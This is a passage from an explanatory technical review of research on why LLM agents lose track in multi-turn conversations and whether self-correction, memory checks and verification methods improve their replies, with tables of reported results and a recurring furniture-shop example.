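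Every piece stays in the tested model's context. The model also gets more chances in the split version, because the conversation continues after a wrong answer and ends as soon as an answer is right. Even so, the 15 models scored on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than they did with the complete instruction. GPT-4.1 dropped from 91.7% to 70.7% on arithmetic and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original scores, so rewording was not the main cause. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces also lowered scores.

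Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times to separate ability from reliability. They measured ability as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. They conclude that the models mainly became less reliable, but their measure is biased toward this conclusion. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a model that drops from ten right answers in ten runs to five keeps a perfect ability score, and the whole drop counts as unreliability.

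They also tried restating what the user had already said. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks:

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

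Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Repeating all the pieces in a final message recovered about half, but in real use, it isn't possible to know in advance which message will be the last. The models still scored 18 and 14 points lower with that final message than with the one-message list, although it contained everything in the list. The main difference was the conversation before it, including the model's own replies. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answer before they have all the details, fill the gaps with assumptions, and build on their own wrong answers.

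### Misunderstood requests

In February 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offered a different explanation. They divide the chance of a given reply into two factors:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) · P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor measures how well the model carries out a clear request, and the second measures how well it infers the request from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that only the second factor declines, because when the request is uncertain, the model defaults to what an average user would want. They think a larger model would do the same with more confidence.

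In the test, one model read the conversation and wrote out the complete request, and a second model answered the request without seeing the conversation. The first model followed rules that another model had derived from a few failed conversations, each paired with the complete instructions. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% with complete instructions, 48.5% with split ones and 72.6% with the rewritten requests. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 also gained about 20 points. Rewriting recovered a little over half of the loss. Memory retrieval with Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%. The small gain is unsurprising because the conversations were short and the model could already see every message.

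The experiment doesn't show whether the gain comes from a better understanding of the user or from the removal of wrong answers, because rewriting also hides the model's earlier replies from the model that answers. One of the published rules for the rewriting model is to take details only from the user, "ignoring AI responses". Liu and colleagues also argue that the conversation lacks information the model needs, but by the last turn the pieces together contain the whole instruction.

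Both explanations imply that the models can do the tasks, and a training experiment in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, May 2026) supports this. The experiment trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages, without answers from a stronger model. The first stage used example conversations in which the model waits or asks for missing details until it has everything. In the second, each model processed the pieces both as a list in one message and as a conversation. Training brought its word-by-word probabilities for the final answer in the conversation closer to those from the list.

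Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split arithmetic problems from 44.7% to 71.7%, slightly above the 71.5% it had scored with the list before training. The five models reached 92% to 100% of their list scores. The first stage alone brought Llama 3.1 8B to 55.6%, so learning to wait accounted for about 11 points of the 27-point gain. Instructing untrained models to wait made little difference or lowered accuracy.

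This training also reduced token use by 17 to 33% in four of the five models, because they stopped writing long answers based on guesses. Adapting a trained model to database queries or tool calls took at most six hours on an A100 graphics processor. The training improved the smallest model but lowered its score on the one-message list by 7.6 points. The simulated users never changed their minds, although accuracy stayed similar in a small test where they gave false values and later corrected them.

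### Removing the agent's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's earlier replies harm its later ones. They took finished conversations in which the instructions were split across the user's messages, kept those messages, and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote the last reply again.

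Removing the models' replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 (95% interval for the gain 0.013 to 0.041) across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. This restored only about a seventh of the average 0.19 the models had lost when they received the instructions in pieces.

The average change was small, but results varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 22 points on tool calls and fell by 13 on programming. This may be because early tool calls contain guessed values, whereas early versions of a program contain work that the final version needs. Four of the models gained, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points.

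On tasks with right and wrong answers, removing the agent's own replies corrected 50.9% of failures but turned 14.7% of successes into failures. By the same break-even rule as for repeated checking, removal would help only if the original error rate is above 0.147/(0.147 + 0.509), or 22%. The rate was 31% in these conversations, but an agent that already succeeds nine times in ten would probably do worse without its own replies. Some of the reversals must be due to chance, because a model can give a different answer when it tries again. Li and colleagues did not rerun these conversations with the original replies to measure how often this happens.

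In ordinary chats, agents often don't need the full history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations between people and assistants, and had GPT-5 compare the replies four models gave when shown different versions of the history. Replacing each earlier model reply with a one-sentence summary often led to better replies than keeping the full text. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping everything. Both methods used about an eighth of the full context, though each summary needs a model call. Removing all the model's earlier replies lowered quality modestly, and removing the whole history lowered it substantially. A short history was often enough partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages could be answered without any earlier ones.

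Some of the harm comes from details that a model invents or uses once and then repeats. In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and three turns later asked for code using another method, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from the first program into the second, where it caused a bug. Without the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code. In another conversation, a model invented a fact about a novel and kept repeating it. Huang and colleagues also saw models invent a missing detail in split arithmetic problems, treat it as given over several turns, and calculate a wrong answer from it.

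A model judge found such carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). In 27 replies (3.7%), the model repeated a false fact from an earlier reply. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge found no carry-over in the 96 cases they retested. This is limited evidence, since a model can't copy a detail that has been removed. Li and colleagues ran a more convincing test of whether length alone explains the harm. On 264 conversations, replacing replies with a single neutral word raised scores by 0.069, and repeating that word to match the original length raised them by 0.068.

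Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether GPT-5.2 should keep its earlier replies in context. This preserved 99% of the performance of full context with 87% of the tokens, a modest saving compared with the eightfold reduction from summaries.

### Finding the reply that caused the failure

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement raised the score. But 58% of replacements did not change the score and 11% lowered it, and a reply's position was a poor predictor of the effect of replacing it. With about six replacements per conversation, some of the improvements are probably due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the strongest effects, only 43 moved the score in the same direction in all three runs.

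A live agent can't use this method, because it doesn't have the right answer to compare with. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) describes Loci, a method that needs only the user's rejection of a proposal. The agent records what it inferred from each exchange, and Loci estimates which inference was wrong.

Suppose the furniture shop's agent has noted that a customer wants a grey two-seat sofa for under 800 dollars. The customer rejects the only sofa that fits. Of the two remaining sofas, one fails only the seating requirement, and the other fails both colour and price. If the agent considers each note 90% reliable, the simplest version of Loci's formula multiplies a sofa's weight by 0.9 for each requirement it meets and by 0.1 for each one it fails. The first sofa's weight is 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.081, and the second's is 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.009. Dividing each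 weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The note about seating is therefore wrong with probability 0.9, and the notes about colour and price are each wrong with probability 0.1.

Loci deletes a note that is very probably wrong, asks the user about a doubtful one, and otherwise leaves the record unchanged. Morosini and colleagues tested it in guessing games in which Llama 3.1 8B asked its own questions and sometimes misinterpreted the answers. After a wrong guess, the agent needed an average of 8.1 further interactions to find the target with Loci, compared with 20.2 when it asked the user about each note, starting with the latest, and 41.8 when it started over. In each of four categories, Loci needed 46 to 79% fewer interactions than the best alternative.

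Llama was worse at finding its own mistakes. When the program asked the user about every flagged note, it needed 41% fewer interactions when Loci flagged the notes than when the model did. In booking dialogues, where a user can quickly restate a few requirements, the advantage over starting again was small (2.6 interactions compared with 3.2).

In the guessing games, the model had to work out how each question applied to every possible target, and the number of interactions doesn't include this computation. Loci needs a list of everything the user might want, and it assumes that the user's wishes stay the same. If a customer changed the delivery date, Loci could mistake the change for an earlier misunderstanding.

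### Keeping track of finished work

During a long task, an agent needs to know what it has already done as well as what people said. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, September 2026) tests ways of keeping this record. The agent manages a purchasing project with 10 or 15 steps over 44 turns. The user requests steps out of order, cancels one, mentions finished steps again, and once explicitly tells the agent to redo a step. An episode succeeds only if the agent carries out every permitted request exactly once and performs no other step. A program scores the episodes by matching codes exactly, without a model judge.

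The table shows success rates for Qwen3-235B without intermediate reasoning. In the first row, the agent also had the project plan and the last two exchanges.

| What the agent had | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved entries in place of the transcript | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Full transcript | 38% | 50% |
| Transcript and memories from Mem0 | 43% | 45% |
| Transcript and an accurate checklist | 55% | 59% |
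| Transcript and five retrieved entries | 67% | 71% |
| Transcript and a ledger the agent wrote itself | 70% | 79% |
| Transcript and a direct instruction based on the record | 84% | 87% |
| The same, with a program that refuses forbidden steps | 98% | 98% |

These scores are strict because a single wrong turn fails the whole project. If mistakes on different turns were independent, a 38% success rate would mean that 97.8% of turns were right, and a 2% rate that 91.5% were. Retrieval could therefore look adequate when each turn is scored separately and still fail almost every project.

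When the agent saw retrieved entries instead of the transcript, it failed mostly by skipping required steps. The few retrieved entries probably often left out a completed prerequisite or a change of plan, so the agent couldn't tell that a step was ready to carry out. Adding retrieved entries to the full transcript improved the results, which suggests that the missing information caused the harm.

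When agents had the full transcript or the checklist, their most common mistake was repeating a finished step, even though they could see evidence that it was finished. In one episode, the user mentioned a completed insurance step again under a new order number, without asking for it to be redone. The agent wrote that the checklist marked the step as done, then booked it again. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent takes a new request for a finished step as a new order, and acts once it has checked that the prerequisites are complete, without checking whether the step still needs doing. A retrieved message saying that a step is complete doesn't correct this mistake, because the agent can accept the message as true and still treat the request as a new order. An instruction such as "already done" leaves less for the agent to infer.

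Surprisingly, the agent's own unverified ledger worked better than an accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state of the task influences later behaviour more than reading it. Agents that kept the ledger still repeated 21 to 27 steps per 128 episodes.

Models that reason before replying succeeded more often. With reasoning, Qwen3-235B completed 80% of the 10-step projects and 63% of the 15-step ones using the transcript alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in all 32 of its episodes when the plan stated that each step happens only once. The researchers tested retrieval only on models that weren't using reasoning, so a stronger reasoning model might do better than the 0 to 2% in the table.

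The program that refuses forbidden steps is a grounded check, but it depends on a model call that matches each request to a step. When another model reworded the requests, success with this program fell from 100% to 78%. After some mismatches, the program reported to the agent that an unfinished step was complete, and the agent skipped it.

### How a false fact enters memory

A mistake in the message history usually disappears when the conversation ends, but one in long-term memory can return months later. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its notes that Alice graduated in 2015, when the year given in the conversation was 2012. A later question about her graduation will retrieve the false note as easily as a correct one, because both are about the same subject. The agent then has apparent evidence for the wrong year. If it repeats that year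 in a reply and a model takes notes on that conversation too, a second note will support the mistake.

ConsistencyGate checks each fact before storing it. A model rates five times, from 0 to 1, how strongly the available text supports the fact, and the program stores the fact if the average is at least 0.7. Half of the facts in Zhang and Li's test were false, made by changing one detail in true statements. The table gives the results with Qwen2.5-32B. The share of false facts stored is calculated from their figures.

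| Source of the facts | True facts stored | False facts stored | False share of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic texts | 100% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Conversations based on personal profiles | 93% | 54% | 36.7% |
| LoCoMo conversations | 58% | 30% | 34.1% |

On the LoCoMo conversations, the gate rejected 42% of the true facts. If only one candidate fact in ten were false, the same rejection rates would lower the false share of the memory from 10% to 5.4%. For many agents, losing that many true facts would outweigh the improvement. The samples were also small, with 50 pairs of true and false facts from LoCoMo and 41 from the profile-based conversations.

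Both conversation tests began with the true facts already in memory, and the gate compared new statements with what was stored. This setup made false statements easier to detect than they would be in practice, and it meant that the tests could not show whether the gate improves the agent's answers. Such a gate might also reject the sofa customer's new delivery date and keep the old one, because the new date contradicts the stored one.

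Repeating the check helped little. On the synthetic texts, going from one rating to ten lowered the share of false facts from 6.9% to 5.6%, while the time per fact rose from 75 to 683 milliseconds. These percentages come from a less strict setting than the one in the table. The theory predicts a small gain when one model repeats its own mistakes. A faster version uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from a single call and takes 23 to 28 milliseconds. It worked well on the synthetic texts but worse than the five ratings on LoCoMo conversations.

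### Testing notes against their source

A program can remove only the false part of a note instead of rejecting the whole note. ProMem, the system in *Beyond Static Summarization* by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), matches each note to the most relevant turn of the conversation. A small model trained for the task then judges whether the note follows from that turn. If it doesn't, a language model splits the note into separate facts, and the small model tests each one. The language model corrects or deletes the facts that fail. ProMem also looks for events that the first set of notes missed.

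On HaluMem, a benchmark for false memories, 94.7% of ProMem's notes were correct, compared with 86.3% of Mem0's. ProMem answered 63.4% of questions correctly and Mem0 53.0%, but ProMem used more tokens per session (11,590 versus 10,020). Most of the gain in answers probably came from recovering missing facts, since ProMem captured 81% of the facts it should have stored and Mem0 only 43%. MemOS's notes were less accurate than ProMem's, but it captured 85% of the facts and answered more questions correctly (67.2%).

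Comparing a note with a single turn could also cause false rejections in conversation. A note that the sofa will arrive on 21 March doesn't follow from "Could we make it the 21st instead?" and "Of course", because neither message mentions the sofa or the month. The check would need the earlier turn as well.

If each note links to its source, the agent can postpone part of this work until someone asks a question. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, in which a small model first judges whether the retrieved summaries are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the agent reads the linked pages of the original conversation. It can then store what it found as a new note with links to the same pages.

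On LoCoMo, TierMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly, compared with 75.5% using summaries alone and 87.3% when it always read the original messages. It took 6.8 seconds per question, compared with 17.2 when always reading the originals, and used 54% fewer input tokens, or 46% fewer when counting the tokens that the small model reads. The links added 1.5 points overall and 4.2 points on the questions for which the agent consulted the originals.

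The main weakness is deciding when to check the original messages. The small model sent 39% of questions to them, but these included only 72% of the questions that needed them. Zhu and colleagues trained the model to notice missing details, such as a peanut allergy that a summary had reduced to "dietary preferences". A summary with a precise but false delivery date isn't missing a detail of this kind, so the agent might never open the page that would correct it.

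## Experiments on self-correction without outside evidence

An agent whose notes link to the original messages can open those messages when in doubt. Often, though, an agent has nothing to open and must check its answer without outside evidence. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether one such check improves the answer. Most of their tests use mathematics, general knowledge and puzzles, and only the first result below comes from dialogue.

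### A better reply or a truer one

Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, an early and influential form of self-refinement, in 2023. It uses a single model with no extra training. GPT-4's gains differed greatly between tasks. When the task was to write the next reply in a conversation, evaluators preferred the refined reply in about 75% of comparisons and the first draft in about 25%. In school mathematics, the share of problems solved rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

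These scores measure different things. A mathematics answer has to match a known result, while an evaluator who compares two replies may choose the friendlier or more detailed one. Suppose the furniture shop's agent drafts the wrong delivery date, "14 March", and refines it to "Your sofa arrives on 14 March, and our drivers will carry it to any room you like". Many customers would prefer the second reply, although it repeats the wrong date and adds a promise the shop may not keep.

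Weak first drafts may explain part of Self-Refine's gain. Kamoi and colleagues found that its prompts for the first draft contained poor or wrong instructions and examples in mathematics, programming and dialogue, while its prompts for refinement did not. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on another Self-Refine task, writing sentences that use 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly ask for all the concepts, and refinement raised the share included from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues asked for all of them at the start, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% in a single call. Applying Self-Refine's seven-call procedure to these better drafts lowered the share to 75.1%.

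### Correction with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues mainly objected that some earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so models revised only wrong answers and revision could not lower accuracy.

They ran the same procedure with and without this help. The model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory). GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 questions from GSM8K, 1,221 from CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA. GPT-4 answered samples of 200, 200 and 100. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

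| Model and questions | First answer | With the answer key | One unaided round | Two unaided rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

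The gain with the answer key may involve no skill. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the untried options each time it was told its answer was wrong, it would have corrected half of its errors in two rounds and reached 87.9%, close to the measured 89.7%.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Llama 2 did much worse, with its accuracy in mathematics falling from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three questions, which could easily be due to chance.

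Huang and colleagues compared a debate between three copies of GPT-3.5 with majority voting, in which the model answers the same question several times and the program takes the most common answer. GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of GSM8K problems with a single answer. With nine responses per problem, it solved 83.0% by debate and 88.2% by voting. A method may therefore be more accurate than a single answer and still be a poor use of the extra calls.

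### A fair comparison

Kamoi and colleagues turned such objections into a general test. Researchers who claim that a model can correct itself should start from the best first answer it can give, with the same information and equally careful instructions as in the correction step. They must not use the right answers during correction. If they also claim that correction beats other methods, they should compare it with alternatives, such as majority voting, that use a similar amount of computation.

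Several well-known studies did not test self-correction under fair conditions. In one, the program skipped correction when an answer was already right. Another told the model whether its answer matched the answer key. A third asked models to make harmful replies harmless, but its first prompt had not asked for a harmless reply. Among studies published up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which a model improved its answers under fair conditions using only feedback it was prompted to give itself, except on tasks that are unusually easy to check. Models could generally use reliable feedback but had difficulty producing it.

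According to the survey, studies that report failed self-correction should also use strong prompts for the correction step, because a poor review prompt can make a capable model look incapable.

### The wording of the request

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) mainly criticizes the wording of Huang and colleagues' prompts. One prompt told the model to "find problems" with its answer, which suggests that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When asked to find problems, it replied that snakes also live in other places and changed its answer to "tropical forest". When asked instead to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

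Liu and colleagues compared three wordings on six sets of questions. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. The table shows the average percentage of right answers.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | Asked if correct or incorrect | Neutral request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
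| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |

The neutral request prevented the large losses, but the overall gains were only about one percentage point or less, and they were uneven across datasets. GPT-3.5 gained about 38 right answers in roughly 3,500 questions. Of these, 16 came from the 100 HotpotQA questions and one from the 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions.

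Gains were larger in a further test of Qwen 2.5 models, where the 14-billion-parameter version rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K. But the 3-billion-parameter version had scored 85.2% with its first answers. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at school mathematics, so its first answers probably had some other problem, such as their format, which was fixed after the second request.

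Another result suggests that reviewing an answer can help just by giving the model a chance to reason. GPT-3.5 scored 75.4% on CommonSenseQA when it had to answer without explaining its reasoning. A review that gave reasons before its verdict raised the score to 75.9%, which the model also reached in a single call when it explained its reasoning in the first answer.

The two sides disagree less than you would expect from their titles. Huang and colleagues also tried a fairly neutral request at temperature zero, asking GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. Its GSM8K score fell by half a point, while in Liu and colleagues' test of the same model it rose by half a point. For a strong model of that period, a neutral request to check its answer barely changed accuracy and tripled the number of calls.

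### Tasks that suit a second look

Newer models do gain from self-correction on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models in June 2026 on puzzles, hard reasoning questions and word games. Their clearest case was SAT, in which a model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding a solution to a long formula can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is false if A is true and C is false, because the second bracket fails.

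The other tests were BBEH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which require expert knowledge. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after one revision.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
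| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

All five models improved significantly on SAT and on the open BBEH questions. On each of the two multiple-choice tests, only DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite did. The Gemini Pro figures come from two versions of the model, 2.5 Pro for Humanity's Last Exam and 3 Pro for the rest.

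On SAT, revision rarely made a right answer wrong. Claude Haiku corrected 17.9% of all its answers and made none wrong. On the BBEH multiple-choice questions, it corrected 12.75% and made 13.25% wrong, so about a quarter of the answers changed between right and wrong without improving accuracy.

The small gains on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence of self-correction, because a model that starts with very low accuracy can gain by changing its answers at random, as the recurrence for accuracy over rounds predicts. Four of the five models initially scored below the 20% expected from choosing at random among five options. Claude Haiku first got 11.0% right, and revision made more than three quarters of those answers wrong. Its score rose only because it also corrected an eighth of its many wrong answers.

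Two model judges also rated each type of BBEH task for how easily a solver could verify an answer. Revision helped more, on average, on tasks that were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65) and on tasks that required more reasoning (0.54). On tasks with low ratings for both, such as recommending a film, revision helped little or not at all, and sometimes made results worse.

The word games are closer to an agent's choices in conversation, since the model must choose among moves that may all be reasonable. Revision helped some models. Gemini Flash Lite's Wordle score rose from 0.088 to 0.275 out of 1. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku changed its clue on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It apparently took the invitation to reconsider its clue as an instruction to replace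 it. An agent that did this in conversation would rewrite nearly every good reply. Developers can watch for this by recording how often the second draft differs from the first.

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with majority voting or with a fresh attempt, so their study does not meet Kamoi and colleagues' standard for claiming that revision beats other methods. On SAT, a fresh attempt might also fix some errors, and a short program could check the formula perfectly with very little computation.

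### Checking each claim without seeing the draft

In the experiments described so far, the model can read its draft while judging it, which can lead it to repeat what it has just written. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids this. The model drafts an answer and writes questions to test the facts in it. It then answers those questions without seeing the draft, and uses its answers to revise the draft.

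In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and the revised list left her out.

The main experiments used Llama 65B without a search engine or other outside source. When asked to list people in a given profession born in a given city, the model originally gave an average of 0.59 right and 2.95 wrong names per question. With separate checking, it gave 0.38 right and 0.68 wrong. Checking removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones, raising the share of right names from 17% to 36%.

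These losses fairly clearly result from the model's errors on the separate questions, about 70% of which it answered correctly. When the model checks a list of people born in Boston and gets a birthplace wrong, it nearly always names a city other than Boston. For a person born in Boston, this error removes a correct name, so a 30% error rate would remove 30% of the correct names, close to the measured 36%. The same kind of error does no harm for a person born in Denver, because an answer of "Chicago" still removes the name. Such a check is therefore better at removing wrong items than at keeping correct ones.

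The method lost less correct information in short biographies. Ordinary drafts averaged 16.6 claims, of which a fact-checking program supported 55.9%. After the model answered separate questions and explicitly compared each answer with the draft, the biographies averaged 12.3 claims, of which the program supported 71.4%. Multiplying these averages gives about 9.3 right and 7.3 wrong claims per biography before checking, and 8.8 right and 3.5 wrong afterwards. Checking therefore reduced the number of right claims by about half a claim per biography and the number of wrong claims by almost four.

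More of the model's claims were supported when it answered the questions without seeing its draft. The program found support for only 60.8% of the claims when the model wrote the questions and answers in one pass with the draft in view, and for 63.7% when it answered each question separately. The explicit comparison accounted for the rest of the gain. Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions, because models tended to agree with whatever the question stated. A developer would therefore do better to have the model ask "When does the sofa arrive?" than "Does the sofa arrive on 14 March?"

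The method needs a separate call for each question, though these calls can run in parallel. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not compare it with other uses of the same number of calls. It also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. The checked Llama biographies were better overall than those from the search-based system Perplexity AI, but Perplexity AI was more accurate on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also warns that in specialised fields such as engineering, a model without outside data may confirm its own mistakes.

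### Training a model to check and abstain

Models can also be trained to abstain when their answer may be wrong. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, did this with a method called VeriFY. The model answers the question, generates and answers a related question, and then answers the original question again. It abstains unless its two answers to the original question agree.

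The training examples come from the model's own attempts at trivia questions, so many of them contain false answers. Ordinary training would teach the model to repeat these. Altinisik and colleagues therefore trained the model to write the later judgement that something was inconsistent, but not the false answers.

The researchers compared VeriFY with two other methods. One trains the model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. The other samples several answers to each question and abstains if they disagree. An abstention counts as needless if the model answered the question correctly before the method was applied. The table shows percentages of all questions.

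| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Needless abstention | Proper abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, unchanged | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 in total | |
| Trained on past errors | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 15.4 |
| Several samples | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
| VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 79.9 | 14.8 | 5.3 in total | |
| Trained on past errors | 70.2 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
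| Several samples | 58.4 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 18.0 |
| VeriFY | 75.8 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 9.2 |

With Gemma, VeriFY removed 12 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost 2.3 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Training on past errors removed 3.1 more wrong answers than VeriFY but lost 10.4 more right ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does over three times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true of medical advice, but probably not of low-stakes questions.

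Sampling several answers worked almost as well as VeriFY for Gemma. For Llama, sampling left very few wrong answers, but the model needlessly withheld more than a fifth of all answers. VeriFY's clearest advantage is that it behaved similarly across models and did not need repeated sampling.

Many errors remained, with wrong answers falling by 55% for Gemma and only 34% for Llama. Results were weaker on questions unlike those used in training. On HotpotQA, a version of VeriFY raised the accuracy of the answers Gemma gave from 44% to 56%, but the model also withheld 19% of the answers it had previously got right. These tests all used single factual questions. Abstaining could be more useful in a conversation than it appears from the table, because an agent that is unsure could search the message history or ask the customer.

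### Is checking easier than answering?

The case for self-checking rests on the idea that recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding one. The standard example from computer science is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). The idea also holds for simpler constraints, such as whether a sentence contains five required words, or whether a calculation with four given numbers comes to 24. The model already has all the information it needs for the check, which is a different and shorter task than finding the answer.

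Word problems are a mixed case. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, counting the absences twice. On review, it corrected the cost from $18 to $24. The arithmetic in its first answer was correct, so to find the error the model had to interpret the problem again, which is about as hard as solving it. On the whole dataset, such reviews did slightly more harm than good.

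Checking a remembered fact may be no easier than recalling it. If a model learned the wrong year for a battle, its draft and its check will both draw on that wrong year, and their agreement shows only that the memory is stable. This is probably why so many wrong answers passed VeriFY's consistency test. It also fits GPT-4's results on HotpotQA, where having the model review its answers brought no overall improvement.

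Chain-of-Verification worked because not every false statement comes from a false memory. While writing a long list, a model may include a name that it would reject if asked about that person alone, so a separate question can catch the error. Developers could estimate how many of an agent's errors are of this kind by asking about each false claim several times in a fresh context. If the model usually answers correctly, it may be able to correct the error unaided, but if it keeps repeating the false claim, only an outside source will help.

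Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, asked models to make their replies less toxic. Mistral 7B often succeeded, but it succeeded less often at picking the less toxic of two of its own replies. A model may follow an instruction to write more politely without being able to judge which draft is better, so gains from self-refinement are weak evidence that its accept-or-reject verdicts are reliable.

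A single reply from the furniture shop's agent can contain all these kinds of claim. Suppose a customer asks for a grey two-seat sofa and a lamp for under 900 dollars in total, delivered after 21 March. Without outside evidence, the agent can compare the colour and number of seats in its draft with the request, add up the two prices, and detect that a delivery date of 14 March is too early. It can't tell whether the sofa really costs 750 dollars or whether a lorry is free on the 22nd.

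## Conversation systems that check replies against sources or the record

The furniture shop's agent could confirm the sofa's price by looking in the price list. Several conversation systems make similar grounded checks before they reply. These checks catch many errors that a model can't find on its own, but they also reject some true claims and add considerable cost.

### Seven steps to a checked reply

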